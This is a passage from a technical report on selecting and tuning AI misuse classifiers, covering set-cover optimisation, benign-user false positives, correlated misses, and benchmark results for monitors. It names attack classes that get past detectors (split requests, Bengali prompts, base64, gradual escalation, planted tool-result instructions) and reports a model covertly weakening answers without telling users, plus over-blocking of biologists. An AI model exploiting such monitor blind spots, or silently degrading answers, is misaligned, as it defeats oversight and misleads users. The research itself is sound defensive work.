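Even when each classifier flags few benign users, adding up their counts can overstate the total because several classifiers may flag the same people. If the ten classifiers all flag the same 500 benign users, the sum is 5,000, ten times the true number. A developer can check for this by counting the benign users flagged by both classifiers in each pair. The number of distinct benign users flagged is at most the sum of the classifiers' counts, and at least that sum minus the total of all the pairwise overlaps.

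Overlaps don't change the ranking of placements if they are similar everywhere, even when they are large. For example, the ranking would stay the same if every possible placement flagged half as many people as its summed cost. Double counting matters when one good placement overlaps much more than another. For R and S to beat P and Q, they must share more than five of R's six flagged users, even if P and Q share none. If P and Q share one user, R and S can at best tie. So the ranking in the example does reverse, but only because R and S overlap almost completely.

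A different set of prices gives a lower limit on the true cost. The developer divides each user equally among all the candidates that flag that user, so that someone who sets off three candidates adds a third to the cost of each. A placement's total at these prices is never more than the number of people it flags, because each flagged person contributes at most 1. In the example:

| Classifier | Users flagged | Price after dividing shared users |
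|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 5 |
| Q | 5 | 5 |
| R | 6 | 6/2 = 3 |
| S | 9 | 3 + 6/2 = 6 |

R and S form the full cover with the lowest total weight, 9. No full cover can flag fewer than 9 people, and R and S flag exactly 9, so they are optimal. An ordinary set cover solver can do this calculation on a long list. However, the weights can be far below the number of people a particular placement flags. A placement with a single keyword filter flags all ten engineers, although that filter's weight is only 0.5.

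### Checking every placement

With 20 candidate classifiers, there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible sets to deploy. The developer runs all 20 on the same benign traffic and records which users each classifier flags. Users whom no classifier flags can be left out. A computer can then count the distinct users flagged by each set and find the best set exactly.

Suppose 10,000 users in the records set off at least one candidate. The computer can store each classifier's flags as a string of 10,000 bits, which takes 157 blocks of 64 bits. Adding a classifier to a placement takes one operation per block. Checking all the placements takes about 165 million operations, or less than a second. The search takes about three minutes with 30 candidates and two days with 40. It also solves the budget problem, since the computer can record the best coverage for each number of flagged people.

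With five possible thresholds for each of the 20 classifiers, there are too many placements to check, so the developer can return to an integer program. This program gives each benign user an unknown that must be 1 if any deployed classifier flags that user, and it minimises the sum of these unknowns instead of the sum of *uⱼxⱼ*. Merging users with identical flags keeps the program small.

The optimal set of rules is easy to compute, even from a long list of candidates, when each rule flags traffic only if two scores, say one for the prompt and one for the account, both exceed that rule's thresholds. If each attack class and each benign user is a point on a graph of the two scores, every rule covers the points in an upper-right quadrant. Abidha and Ashok show that red-blue set cover with quadrants is solvable in polynomial time.

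### Trading missed classes against flagged users

A developer may prefer to penalise each missed class rather than require full coverage or fix a budget. Miettinen defined this problem in 2008 as positive-negative partial set cover. The goal is to minimise the number of blue elements missed plus the number of red elements covered.

The version of the problem that allows missed attack classes reduces to red-blue set cover. The reduction adds an imaginary classifier for each attack class, which catches only that class. Deploying this classifier represents missing the class. If missing a class is as bad as flagging *w* benign users, the classifier flags *w* imaginary users. Any algorithm for red-blue set cover then works for this problem, but its guarantee is calculated with one extra candidate classifier per attack class.

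In the example with overlap, deploying nothing costs 6*w*, deploying R alone costs 6 + 2*w*, and deploying R with S costs 9. Deploying nothing is best if *w* is below 1.5 users per 10,000, and deploying R with S is best if *w* is above 1.5, so R alone is never better than both other options. If the developer added the classifiers' separate costs, counting shared benign users twice, R alone would look best for any *w* between 1.5 and 2.

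Maximising covered classes minus flagged users gives the same best placement, but approximation guarantees don't carry over between the two forms. When covered classes and flagged users nearly cancel, a small error in either can be many times larger than the difference. *Maximizing the Margin between Desirable and Undesirable Elements in a Covering Problem* (2025) studies this kind of objective. Iyer and Bilmes report that a difference between two submodular functions cannot be approximated in the worst case, and recommend fixing a coverage target or a budget instead.

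### When a second flag should count

Counting each person once assumes that a second flag does no further harm. That is true of suspensions, because a second classifier can't suspend an account that is already suspended. It is also roughly true when two classifiers block the same request, since the user loses only one answer. If they block different requests from the same user, the user loses two answers, so the developer should count requests instead of people.

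Delays are different again. If each flag causes its own ten-second check, one after another, two flags cost twenty seconds and adding is exactly right. Most cases lie somewhere between these extremes. In the example, R and S flag three people once and six people twice:

| Harm of a second flag, relative to the first | Total harm of R and S | Total harm of P and Q |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 10 |
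| One tenth | 9.6 | 10 |
| One half | 12 | 10 |
| The same | 15 | 10 |

R and S remain the better choice only if a second flag does less than a sixth as much harm as the first.

If each additional flag does no more harm than the one before, the total harm is still submodular and the *r* × *H(d)* bound still holds. The guarantee is better when repeated flags add some harm than when they add none. Iyer and Bilmes consider functions that grow with the square root, so that four flags do twice as much harm as one. Overlap then weakens the guarantee by a factor of at most about √*K* instead of *K*. With five classifiers, that is 2.2 instead of 5.

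The theory fails when later flags do more harm than earlier ones. Suppose the service ignores a first flag but suspends anyone who sets off two different classifiers. R and S each suspend nobody alone, but together they suspend six people in 10,000, while P and Q suspend none. Adding R when S is already present therefore does more harm than deploying R alone, so returns no longer diminish. Summing the separate harms of R and S gives zero, so the sum is no longer a cautious estimate. A developer with a short list can still check every placement, using the real suspension rule to count the harm.

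Minimising the number of different people flagged can also be unfair, because it favours classifiers that keep flagging the same people, such as the ten security engineers who set off every keyword filter. Leaving ten people hardly able to use the service may be worse than having 20 people each lose one answer. A developer who thinks so can give more weight to each additional flag on the same person, or limit how many deployed classifiers may flag any one person. Either change can lead back to a placement that flags more people in total.

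## Which benign users are flagged, and how well can this be measured?

The ten security engineers who set off every keyword filter are hypothetical, but real classifiers also concentrate their false flags on a few professions. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Yet they sent most requests about biology and chemistry to a weaker model. If few sessions concern those subjects, a biologist could lose nearly all access to the model without much effect on the average.

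A small independent test from around the time of the launch, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gives rates by subject. It used the first 15 questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a standard collection of multiple-choice exam questions:

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
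| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The classifiers blocked 43 of the 120 questions (36%), including one about natural selection in giraffes. They blocked an average of 72% in the four subjects with the most blocks and none in the other four, so the overall rate depends on the mix of questions. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered all 120.

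The samples are too small to rank the blocked subjects. If the true rates for high-school biology and virology were equal, a gap as wide as 15 to 11 would appear about one time in ten. But chance can't explain the difference between biology and mathematics.

Tests of the model's ability had the same problem. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice, once with the weaker model answering the refused questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered the overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but it lowered the score on graduate-level science questions from 93.18% to 55.56%.

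### Who falls inside the safety margin

Some false positives are deliberate because they fall inside Anthropic's safety margin. The margin catches more harmful requests and limits what a weak jailbreak achieves. Anthropic argues that many jailbreaks are narrow and get an attacker answers only to requests in the margin, which are unlikely to do harm.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

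| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, tampering with logs | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block until better access controls exist |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing malware | Allow, apart from errors in the safety margin |

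"Dual use" means that the same request can help an attacker or a defender. For example, a penetration tester breaks into a client's systems with permission, to find weaknesses before a criminal does. The tester and the criminal differ in who they are and what they are authorised to do, and a classifier often can't tell this from the text.

Anthropic defines a false positive as a flag on a use that the classifier isn't intended to block. By that definition, blocking an authorised penetration tester is not a false positive. In the covering model, however, the cost is the number of benign users flagged, which includes the tester. A company's own false positive rate can therefore leave out many of the benign users its classifiers flag.

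A policy change can also look like an improvement in accuracy. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says users of its coding tool should expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards than with Fable 5. Part of the reduction comes from a decision to let the new model look for software vulnerabilities. Suppose 40 of every 100 earlier interventions concerned such searches. Allowing the searches removes all 40. If retraining then removes 20 of the other 60, the total falls by 60%, even though retraining removed only a third of the interventions left after the policy change.

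### Biology before and after August 2026

Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5 because it judged that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Legitimate research is hard to distinguish from such work. For example, Anthropic notes that scientists making live vaccines must grow the pathogen they want to protect against. The company could instead have delayed the release for weeks or months while it built a more precise classifier. Releasing the model early benefited people in other fields, but biologists had legitimate requests blocked.

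Users complained at once. According to Silicon Canals, the question "What are mitochondria" went to Opus 4.8, as did questions about mRNA vaccines. *It blocked us at 'hello'* recounts a report by Mike Famulare, a disease modeler at an institute within the Gates Foundation, that Fable 5 blocked even "Hello". The classifiers also read stored memory and files, so they may have been triggered by the subject of Famulare's work. If so, rewording the greeting would not have helped. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* mentions users whose sessions stopped mid-task.

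Even a supporter, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes this remark alongside much angrier ones about a separate restriction on AI development. Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers to requests in that field without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect 0.03% of traffic, but if the affected researchers produced 0.1% of traffic, that would be 30% of their requests. The company apologised, made the restriction visible and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

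In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier. The company rewrote the rules that define which content to block, described benign uses in more detail, and asked internal and external experts to comment. It then produced new training data from the rules and checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests. In the company's testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%.

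People who ask about lab results, symptoms or coursework gained most. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, and Anthropic says that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Fallbacks to the weaker model could drop by 85% without any improvement for professionals. If professionals made 150 of every 1,000 requests that fell back at launch, eliminating the other 850 fallbacks would produce the 85% reduction.

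### Exchanges, sessions and people

The earlier figure of a 39% chance of at least one false flag a year assumed 1,000 exchanges, a rate of 0.05% per exchange and independent flags. In a service with a million such users, the classifiers produce about 500,000 false flags a year. How many people they affect depends on how concentrated the flags are:

| Users who can receive false flags | Their rate per exchange | People flagged at least once | Flags per flagged person |
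|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.05% | 394,000 | 1.3 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.5% | 99,000 | 5 |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 10,000 | 50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 1,000 | 500 |

Which kind of classifier an optimiser will favour depends on whether the developer counts flags or people. These rows have the same number of flags, but the last row is better by a factor of nearly 400 when counting people, even though it makes the service almost useless for 1,000 of them.

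It also makes published rates hard to compare. Anthropic has given rates per query, per session and as a share of traffic. If a session has 20 exchanges and flags are independent, flagging 0.05% of exchanges means flagging about 1% of sessions, and flagging 5% of sessions means flagging about 0.26% of exchanges. A rate from OpenAI or Google would be comparable only if it used the same unit, a similar mix of users and the same definition of a false positive.

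Counting flags can also miss part of the harm. Because a fallback lasts until the user switches back, one flag at the start of a 30-message conversation can mean 30 weaker answers.

### Weights and caps for groups of users

A developer who cares about concentration can include it in the integer program. Let *uᵍⱼ* be the number of benign users in group *g* that classifier *j* flags, and *hᵍ* the harm of flagging one of them. The classifier's cost is then the sum of *hᵍuᵍⱼ* over all groups. This is still an ordinary set cover problem, so the greedy guarantee and the exact methods apply.

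Suppose 100 of every 10,000 benign users in the four-classifier example are security professionals, and no user sets off more than one classifier:

| Classifier | Professionals flagged | Others flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Q | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| R | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| S | 1 | 8 | 9 |

P and Q together flag 10 users, 9 of whom are professionals, while R and S flag 15, of whom 2 are professionals. If flagging a professional is *w* times as harmful as flagging anyone else, the total harm is 9*w* + 1 for P and Q and 2*w* + 13 for R and S. R and S are therefore the better choice when *w* exceeds 12/7 (about 1.7). A weight of 2 is easy to defend if professionals depend on the service for their work and other users lose only an occasional answer.

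The developer can instead cap the share of each group that a placement may flag. This adds a condition to the program for each group that the sum of *uᵍⱼxⱼ* may not exceed the group's limit. A cap of 5% for professionals rules out P and Q, which flag 9% of them, and leaves R and S. R and S flag seven fewer professionals than P and Q, but twelve more people in the rest of the population.

Unlike weights, caps can make full coverage impossible. With a cap of 1%, no placement in the example covers all six attack classes, so the developer must raise the cap or leave a class uncovered. The greedy rule's guarantee also doesn't extend to caps, because the rule can reach a group's cap early and then be unable to cover the remaining classes. An integer-programming solver can handle caps on a list of moderate length.

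### How large a sample has to be

Weights and caps need a separate false positive rate for each group, and low rates are hard to measure. At a rate of 0.05%, a sample of 5,000 benign conversations contains 2.5 flags on average. It has an 8% chance of containing none and an 11% chance of containing five or more, which would make the estimate at least twice the true rate.

| Conversations sampled | Flags expected | Range of 95% of estimates |
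|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.5 | 0% to 0.12% |
| 20,000 | 10 | 0.02% to 0.085% |
| 200,000 | 100 | 0.04% to 0.06% |

Choosing between classifiers takes even more data. A developer who tests each classifier on a separate sample needs about 700,000 conversations per classifier to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between flag rates of 0.05% and 0.04%. Testing both on the same conversations usually requires fewer, because the results on which they agree cancel out.

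These calculations assume that the flags are independent. If 100 flags come from five people who each received 20, the relative standard error is about 1/√5, or 45%, instead of 10%, so the sample gives a poor estimate of how common such people are. A developer who wants a rate per person should sample people, and sample small groups more heavily than their share of traffic.

A large provider can avoid much of this difficulty by running a candidate classifier on all its traffic without acting on the flags. At a flag rate of 0.05%, a million exchanges produce about 500 flags, few enough for staff to read. Almost all traffic is benign, so total traffic can serve as the denominator of the false positive rate. The provider then only has to decide which of the flagged requests were benign.

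### Who labels a request benign

Occasional mistakes by reviewers have little effect on the measured false positive rate, but they can distort precision, the share of flags that are correct, much more. Take the earlier example of 509 flags, of which 9 are malicious and 500 benign. If reviewers wrongly judge 5% of the benign ones to be malicious, they report 475 false positives, only 5% too few. But they also report 34 attacks instead of 9, which raises the measured precision from 1.8% to 6.7%.

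Disagreement about dual-use requests distorts the count far more. If 300 of the 500 flags on benign users fall on professionals whose requests the policy is meant to block, a reviewer who follows the policy counts 200 false positives, while one who asks whether the user was innocent counts 500. Mistakes in the policy can also carry over into the test set. If the same rules produce both the training data and the test labels, and one of them wrongly treats a harmless topic as a weapons risk, the classifier can learn that mistake and the test will mark it as correct. To catch such mistakes, outside specialists could label part of the sample without seeing the rules.

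They would still label some misuse as benign, because it looks like ordinary science. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* (2026) describes people who hid both their location and the purpose of their work. A reviewer who sees only one biology request from such a person may label it benign. Reviewers who see the account's history will make fewer such errors, but this intrudes more on users' privacy.

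Review also depends on who has access to the data. Anthropic introduced its 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 partly to help identify false positives. With Fable 5.1, it announced a system in which business customers store the data themselves and, by default, do any human review. This protects customers' privacy, but different organisations may apply different standards to the same kind of request.

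### Users who leave or rephrase

People change their behaviour after being flagged, which distorts flag counts. Suppose 1,000 biologists each send ten requests a week and a classifier flags 90% of them, or 9,000 requests. If 800 of the biologists give up on the service, the weekly total falls by 80% to 1,800, even though the classifier hasn't changed. Comparing flags in live traffic before and after retraining a classifier can therefore overstate the improvement. Running the old and new classifiers on the same stored requests removes this error, but the sample will still be missing requests that people stopped sending.

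Rephrasing can raise or lower the number of false flags. Anthropic advises users to edit a blocked message before they retry, because the original can trigger the classifier again while it remains in the conversation. A user who needs four attempts at one task may produce three false flags. Another who has learned to avoid certain words produces none, but still spends time on every prompt and may get a vaguer answer. Counting abandoned and delayed tasks would measure the burden on users better than counting flags.

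User reports fill some of the gap, but people who leave rarely send them. People also can't report an intervention they don't know about, which was a particular problem with the hidden restriction on AI development.

### Verified access

A provider can also reduce the burden on benign users by exempting some users from a classifier after checking who they are. In 2025 Anthropic gave some users access to models without certain classifiers. Staff manually checked whether each user's organisation was legitimate, whether it complied with Anthropic's policies and how well it protected information.

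The company now runs two larger programmes. The Cyber Verification Program reduces the cyber safeguards on some models for people who do defensive security work. The Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Claude Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version of Fable 5.1, with safeguards designed for research and development. Safeguards in other fields stay in place, so a verified biologist doesn't get help with hacking. A separate product could serve the same purpose. In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for drug discovery and other research (Poltorak, 2026, *Researchers say Anthropic's release of Claude Science will help*). If such a product has its own classifiers, the provider can set their thresholds to suit scientists.

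Verification can change which placement is best. Suppose 80 of the 100 security professionals in the example obtain an exemption from all four classifiers, and they are typical of the group. P and Q then flag 1.8 professionals on average instead of 9, and their total falls from 10 to 2.8. The total for R and S falls only from 15 to 13.4, because most of the people they flag aren't professionals. A flag on a professional must now be about 8.6 times as harmful as any other flag for R and S to be the better choice, up from 1.7.

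The 20 professionals without verification still have a 9% chance of being flagged under P and Q. They may be students, freelancers or people in ineligible countries. Mythos 5.1, for example, was available only to a set of US organisations at launch. P and Q would now meet a cap on the number of flagged professionals, but not a cap on the rate among those still subject to the classifiers. With P and Q deployed, the exemptions alone would cut the number of benign users flagged by 72%, without making the classifiers more accurate.

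Exemptions also remove coverage. If an attacker passes the vetting or takes over a verified account, nothing on that account detects the attack classes that only the classifiers it is exempt from can catch. Organisations that serve many people are especially hard to vet. In the case that Tom's Guide describes, some requests reached Claude through a platform used by numerous life scientists, including virologists with ties to military institutions. The provider therefore needs a separate list of the attack classes covered for verified users, and may want to keep at least the account-history classifier running on them.

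## What if a classifier catches only part of an attack class?

So far, this report has assumed that a classifier catches either all of an attack class or none of it. Real classifiers catch only some of the attacks in a class, so the developer needs to know which attacks each one misses, as well as how many.

### Recall has diminishing returns

Let *Rᵢ(A)* be the share of attacks in class *i* that at least one classifier in placement *A* flags. This function is monotone and submodular.

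The earlier proof for coverage works here too, with individual attacks in place of attack classes, because *Rᵢ(A)* is the number of attacks that *A* covers divided by the size of the class.

Diminishing returns hold however strongly the classifiers' misses are correlated, because the proof doesn't depend on how the misses are related. They also hold when the classifiers are language models whose verdicts vary from run to run, because averaging over the possible verdicts preserves diminishing returns. The proof does require that the service act whenever any classifier fires and that the classifiers not pool their evidence.

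### Why miss rates don't simply multiply

Correlated misses do break a common shortcut. If two classifiers each miss 10% of attacks, it is tempting to multiply the miss rates, get 1%, and expect a combined recall of 99%. This is right only if the second classifier catches 90% of the attacks that the first one misses. If it catches a share *q* of them, the combined recall is 0.9 + 0.1*q*:

| Share of the first classifier's misses that the second catches | Combined recall |
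|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 50% | 95% |
| 90% (independent misses) | 99% |
| 100% | 100% |

Misses tend to coincide because some attacks are harder to detect than others. Suppose two classifiers both catch every easy attack, and each has an independent 80% chance of catching a hard one. If half of the attacks are hard, each classifier has 90% recall, but the pair misses 2% of attacks instead of the 1% it would miss if all misses were independent. If instead a tenth of the attacks are impossible for either to detect and the rest are easy, each still has 90% recall, but the pair misses 10%. Bhargav, Sundaram and Ghasemi (2025), in *Robust Information Selection for Hypothesis Testing with Misclassification Penalties*, assume that information sources are independent given the true state of the world. For misuse classifiers, that assumption would be reasonable only if all attacks in a class were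 about equally hard to detect.

Published tables usually give each classifier's recall but not how much the attacks caught by different classifiers overlap. Wang and colleagues tested classifiers, which they call guardrails, on nine kinds of attack. The table shows the recall of four of these classifiers on four kinds of attack for which every classifier received the same prompts. The first three read the user's prompt. The fourth, Gradient Cuff, also uses the protected model's tendency to refuse.

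| Attack | Prompt Guard | WildGuard | GuardReasoner | Gradient Cuff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks collected online | 100% | 97% | 99% | 94% |
| Requests broken into disguised parts | 6% | 50% | 64% | 87% |
| Harmful requests in Bengali | 0% | 20% | 65% | 85% |
| Conversations that lead gradually to harm | 0.5% | 24% | 26% | 35% |

In the last row, the combined recall of all four classifiers could be anywhere from 35% to 86%. It is 35% if the three weaker classifiers catch only attacks that Gradient Cuff also catches, and 86% if no two classifiers catch the same attack. Multiplying the miss rates gives an estimated recall of 64%, which could be far too high or far too low.

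*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports a small experiment in which three general-purpose language models voted on whether prompts were harmful. The best single model detected 90% of the harmful prompts, and the vote detected 94%. If all three models had 90% recall and their misses were independent, a majority vote would detect 97%. The gap is only weak evidence that the models tend to miss the same prompts, because the other two models may have been weaker and the test had only 100 prompts, some of them benign.

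A developer can run all candidate classifiers on the same attacks and record every verdict. They can then calculate the combined recall of any placement by counting the attacks it catches, instead of guessing.

### A recall target for every class

Suppose the developer wants at least 90% recall in every class. Adding up the recalls doesn't express this, because recalls of 100% and 80% have the same sum as 90% and 90%. The solution is to cap each class at its target before adding. If *τᵢ* is the target for class *i*, the measure of protection becomes:

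*F(A)* = the sum over all classes of min(*Rᵢ(A)*, *τᵢ*)

With two classes and targets of 90%, recalls of 100% and 80% now give 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7, short of the required 1.8. *F* reaches the sum of the targets only when every class reaches its own target. Capping and adding both preserve diminishing returns, so this is a single submodular cover problem. The greedy rule therefore applies, adding at each step the classifier with the lowest cost per unit of capped recall gained.

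We can get a guarantee by counting the test attacks caught instead of using percentages. Each class then has a required number of catches, and catches beyond that number don't count. If costs add, Wolsey's factor of *H(m)* applies, where *m* is the largest number of catches that count for any one classifier on its own. With 20 classes, 200 test attacks in each and a target of 180 per class, *m* is at most 3,600 and the factor is at most 8.77. With yes-or-no coverage of 20 classes, the factor is at most 3.60.

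That is a weak guarantee, but an exact solver can still handle many such problems. The integer program gets one unknown for each test attack, which can be 1 only if a deployed classifier flags that attack. It also gets one condition for each class, which requires enough of that class's unknowns to be 1. Attacks in the same class that set off exactly the same candidate classifiers can share an unknown.

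The new program can also find placements that the old one would reject. Two classifiers that each catch 70% of an attack class both miss a 90% cut-off, so a yes-or-no table would list the class as uncovered, but together they may catch anywhere from 70% to 100% of it.

### The worst class under a fixed budget

A developer with a fixed false-positive budget might instead maximize the lowest recall across attack classes, since attackers can look for the class the classifiers catch least often. This goal is much harder to approximate.

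The greedy rule fails even with two attack classes and a budget of two classifiers. Suppose two specialists each catch all of a different class and none of the other, and two generalists each catch a different 1% of both classes. Adding a specialist first leaves worst-class recall at 0%, while adding a generalist raises it to 1%. The rule therefore picks a generalist, then the other one, and ends with a worst-class recall of 2%, although the two specialists would have reached 100%.

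Krause, McMahan and colleagues show in *Selecting Observations against Adversarial Objectives* that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction, however small, of the best possible worst-class recall. This is because in ordinary set cover, where every classifier catches all or none of each class, the worst-class recall is 1 for a full cover and 0 for anything else. When a full cover fits the budget, an algorithm that guarantees even a billionth of the best recall must therefore find one, which means solving set cover exactly.

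Useful guarantees become possible if the algorithm may exceed the budget. The team's algorithm, SATURATE, which also appears in *Robust Submodular Observation Selection* (2008), searches for the highest recall level that every class can reach:

1. Pick a recall level *c* halfway between the lowest and highest levels still under consideration.
2. Cap every class at *c*, and run the greedy rule until all classes reach it.
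3. If the resulting placement costs at most *α* times the budget, save it and search above *c*. Otherwise, search below *c*.
4. Stop when the remaining range is small, which usually took 10 to 15 rounds in the team's experiments.

Suppose each class has the same number of test attacks, and let *m* now be the largest number that any one classifier catches across all classes. If *α* is 1 + ln *m* and step 3 fails, then no placement within the original budget reaches *c*. The final placement therefore does at least as well on its worst class as the best placement within the budget, and it uses at most *α* times the budget. For 20 classes with 100 test attacks each, *α* can be as high as 8.6, so a budget of 10 benign users in 10,000 could grow to 86. The hardness of set cover rules out a substantially smaller factor in general.

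In practice, the team set *α* to 1, which stays within the budget but gives up the guarantee. They used this version to choose among 167 places to measure rainfall, aiming to reduce the largest uncertainty at any location. SATURATE did much better than the plain greedy rule. It came close to a carefully tuned search method, beat it when placing 30 or more sensors, and ran 5 to 10 times faster on larger problems. Its average uncertainty was also comparable to that from minimising the average directly. In *Sensor Placement for Outbreak Detection in Computer Security*, the same team applies SATURATE to detecting computer viruses as they spread through a network, including when some sensors fail.

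The plain greedy rule sometimes does better. *Robust Subset Selection by Greedy and Evolutionary Pareto Optimization* (2022) compares methods for choosing people to spread a message through a social network when it is uncertain how the message will spread. In that comparison, a greedy algorithm performed about as well as SATURATE and took less time.

With 20 candidate classifiers, the developer needs neither algorithm, because a computer can check every placement.

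### Thresholds as a menu

A classifier with an adjustable threshold gives the developer a menu of recalls and false positive rates, from which at most one entry can be in force. Here are invented menus for two classifiers and one attack class:

| Classifier and setting | Recall | Benign users flagged per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| U, strict | 50% | 2 |
| U, medium | 80% | 5 |
| U, lenient | 92% | 20 |
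| V, strict | 40% | 1 |
| V, medium | 75% | 4 |
| V, lenient | 90% | 18 |

If the target is to catch 90% of attacks, the lowest-cost single classifier is V on its lenient setting, at a cost of 18. Running both classifiers on medium has a cost of only 9, and it reaches the target if V catches at least half of the attacks that U misses. The pair would catch 95% if their misses were independent, but only 80% if V caught nothing that U misses. Two moderately strict classifiers can therefore reach the target while flagging half as many benign users as one lenient classifier, but only if their misses differ enough.

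The developer usually doesn't need to enforce the limit of one entry per classifier, because picking two thresholds for the same classifier wouldn't improve an exact solver's solution. If the greedy rule loosens a threshold it chose earlier, the developer should count only the additional benign users affected by the change.

Some menus don't have this nested structure, for example when the options are two sets of instructions for the same language model. If the service can run only one of them, the integer program needs a constraint that the *xⱼ* for that model's settings add up to at most 1.

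Setting a threshold well may matter more than processing the scores in a sophisticated way. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues) tested a simple monitor that raises an alarm when a score crosses a threshold calibrated to control the risk of errors. This monitor was competitive with more advanced ones that apply statistical tests as the model generates its answer.

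### Split requests and planted instructions

The most detailed recent measurements for AI agents cover two classes from the running example: harmful requests split over several messages, and malicious instructions in tool results. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) builds about 6,200 transcripts and tests 17 monitor configurations on them. Fourteen used general-purpose language models with different instructions, and three used models trained for safety classification.

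The main accuracy measure is AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting as half. A perfect monitor has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Pramod and colleagues also report the highest recall at any threshold that flags no more than 10% of benign transcripts. With Google's open model Gemma 4 as the monitor, four configurations performed as follows:

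| What the monitor judges | Split requests: AUC | Split requests: recall | Planted instructions: AUC | Planted instructions: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest action, seen alone | 0.904 | 78% | 0.921 | 82% |
| The content of the whole conversation | 0.960 | 96% | 0.521 | No usable threshold |
| The agent's latest action, in the context of the conversation | 0.952 | 94% | 0.985 | 99.7% |
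| Suspicious passages that a first step extracts | 0.953 | 93% | 0.990 | 99.5% |

The monitor that judges content is the best of the four on split requests but performs close to chance on planted instructions. Every transcript in the planted-instruction group contains such an instruction, and in the benign ones the agent ignores it. The content is suspicious either way, and even at its strictest setting the monitor flags 63% of the benign transcripts. Its AUC on this group therefore measures how well it separates successful attacks from failed ones, not whether it detects planted instructions. The 63% is also not a false positive rate for everyday traffic, where such instructions are rare.

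The pattern held for other monitor models. When judging content, only three of nine models had a usable threshold for planted instructions, and those three caught 15% to 26% of the attacks. The trained safety classifiers also did worse on this class. With its standard policy, Llama Guard 4 caught 83% of split requests but 49% of successful planted instructions, while Qwen3Guard caught 69% and 24%.

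With a 90% cut-off for counting a class as covered, the monitor that judges actions in context covers both classes alone. But allowing it to flag up to 10% of benign transcripts is very loose for a large service, and the monitors often have no stricter setting available. Many monitors gave their highest score to a noticeable share of benign transcripts, so any threshold that flagged attacks would flag those too. At a limit of 2%, Gemma's three main configurations had no usable threshold in five of the six pairings of configuration and class.

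A classifier with a high AUC can still catch only part of an attack class. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an AUC of 0.945 when judging the content of split requests, but it gave only whole-number scores from 1 to 10. A threshold of 9 flagged 13.7% of benign transcripts. The only stricter threshold, 10, flagged no benign transcripts but caught 55% of the attacks.

Recall also doesn't measure when a flag arrives. Pramod and colleagues define a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes with the tool call that achieves the attacker's goal. On split requests, even the best Gemma configuration, which extracts passages, put its first flag inside the window in only about 50% of harmful transcripts. When the threshold was fixed in advance on separate benign transcripts, that share fell to 38%. The first flag came early in 52% of harmful transcripts and late in 2%,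 and the monitor never flagged the other 8%.

For a developer who wants to stop misuse, most of the early flags are successes. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early flags from three monitors. Eighteen concerned preparation, such as drafting a phishing email, two concerned steps that were already harmful, and one was a plain mistake. If early flags count as catches and late ones as misses, the monitor with the fixed threshold stopped about 90% of these attacks in time. The exact start of the window is also uncertain. Language models marked it, and two of them chose the same message in only 67.5% of the 40 transcripts checked.

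### No type of detector leads everywhere

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (2025) shows similar unevenness for single prompts in its BELLS results, which cover 11 categories of harm and three families of jailbreak. Some specialised detectors caught almost no harmful questions that were asked directly. One product, LLM Guard, did well against some sophisticated jailbreaks but caught none of the requests in base64, a simple text encoding. Some detectors flagged any prompt that used a jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe. No system detected more than 80% of attacks in every category. General-purpose language models with a one-line instruction did better than the specialised products.

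The successor benchmark, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), tested 33 systems from 17 developers and partly reverses that last result. The best specialised and general-purpose systems detected 93% to 96% of undisguised harmful content, and the specialised ones typically ran about five times as fast. General-purpose models had the higher median detection rate on three of four jailbreak datasets. The two best dedicated detectors led on prompt injection.

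These results favour deploying a mix of detector types, though they don't show which mix is best. For example, a fast specialised classifier could check all content while a general-purpose model looks for jailbreaks. Detection rates alone don't show whether the general-purpose model would catch what the classifier misses, because they don't measure how much the attacks caught by each overlap.

### What a test without misses proves

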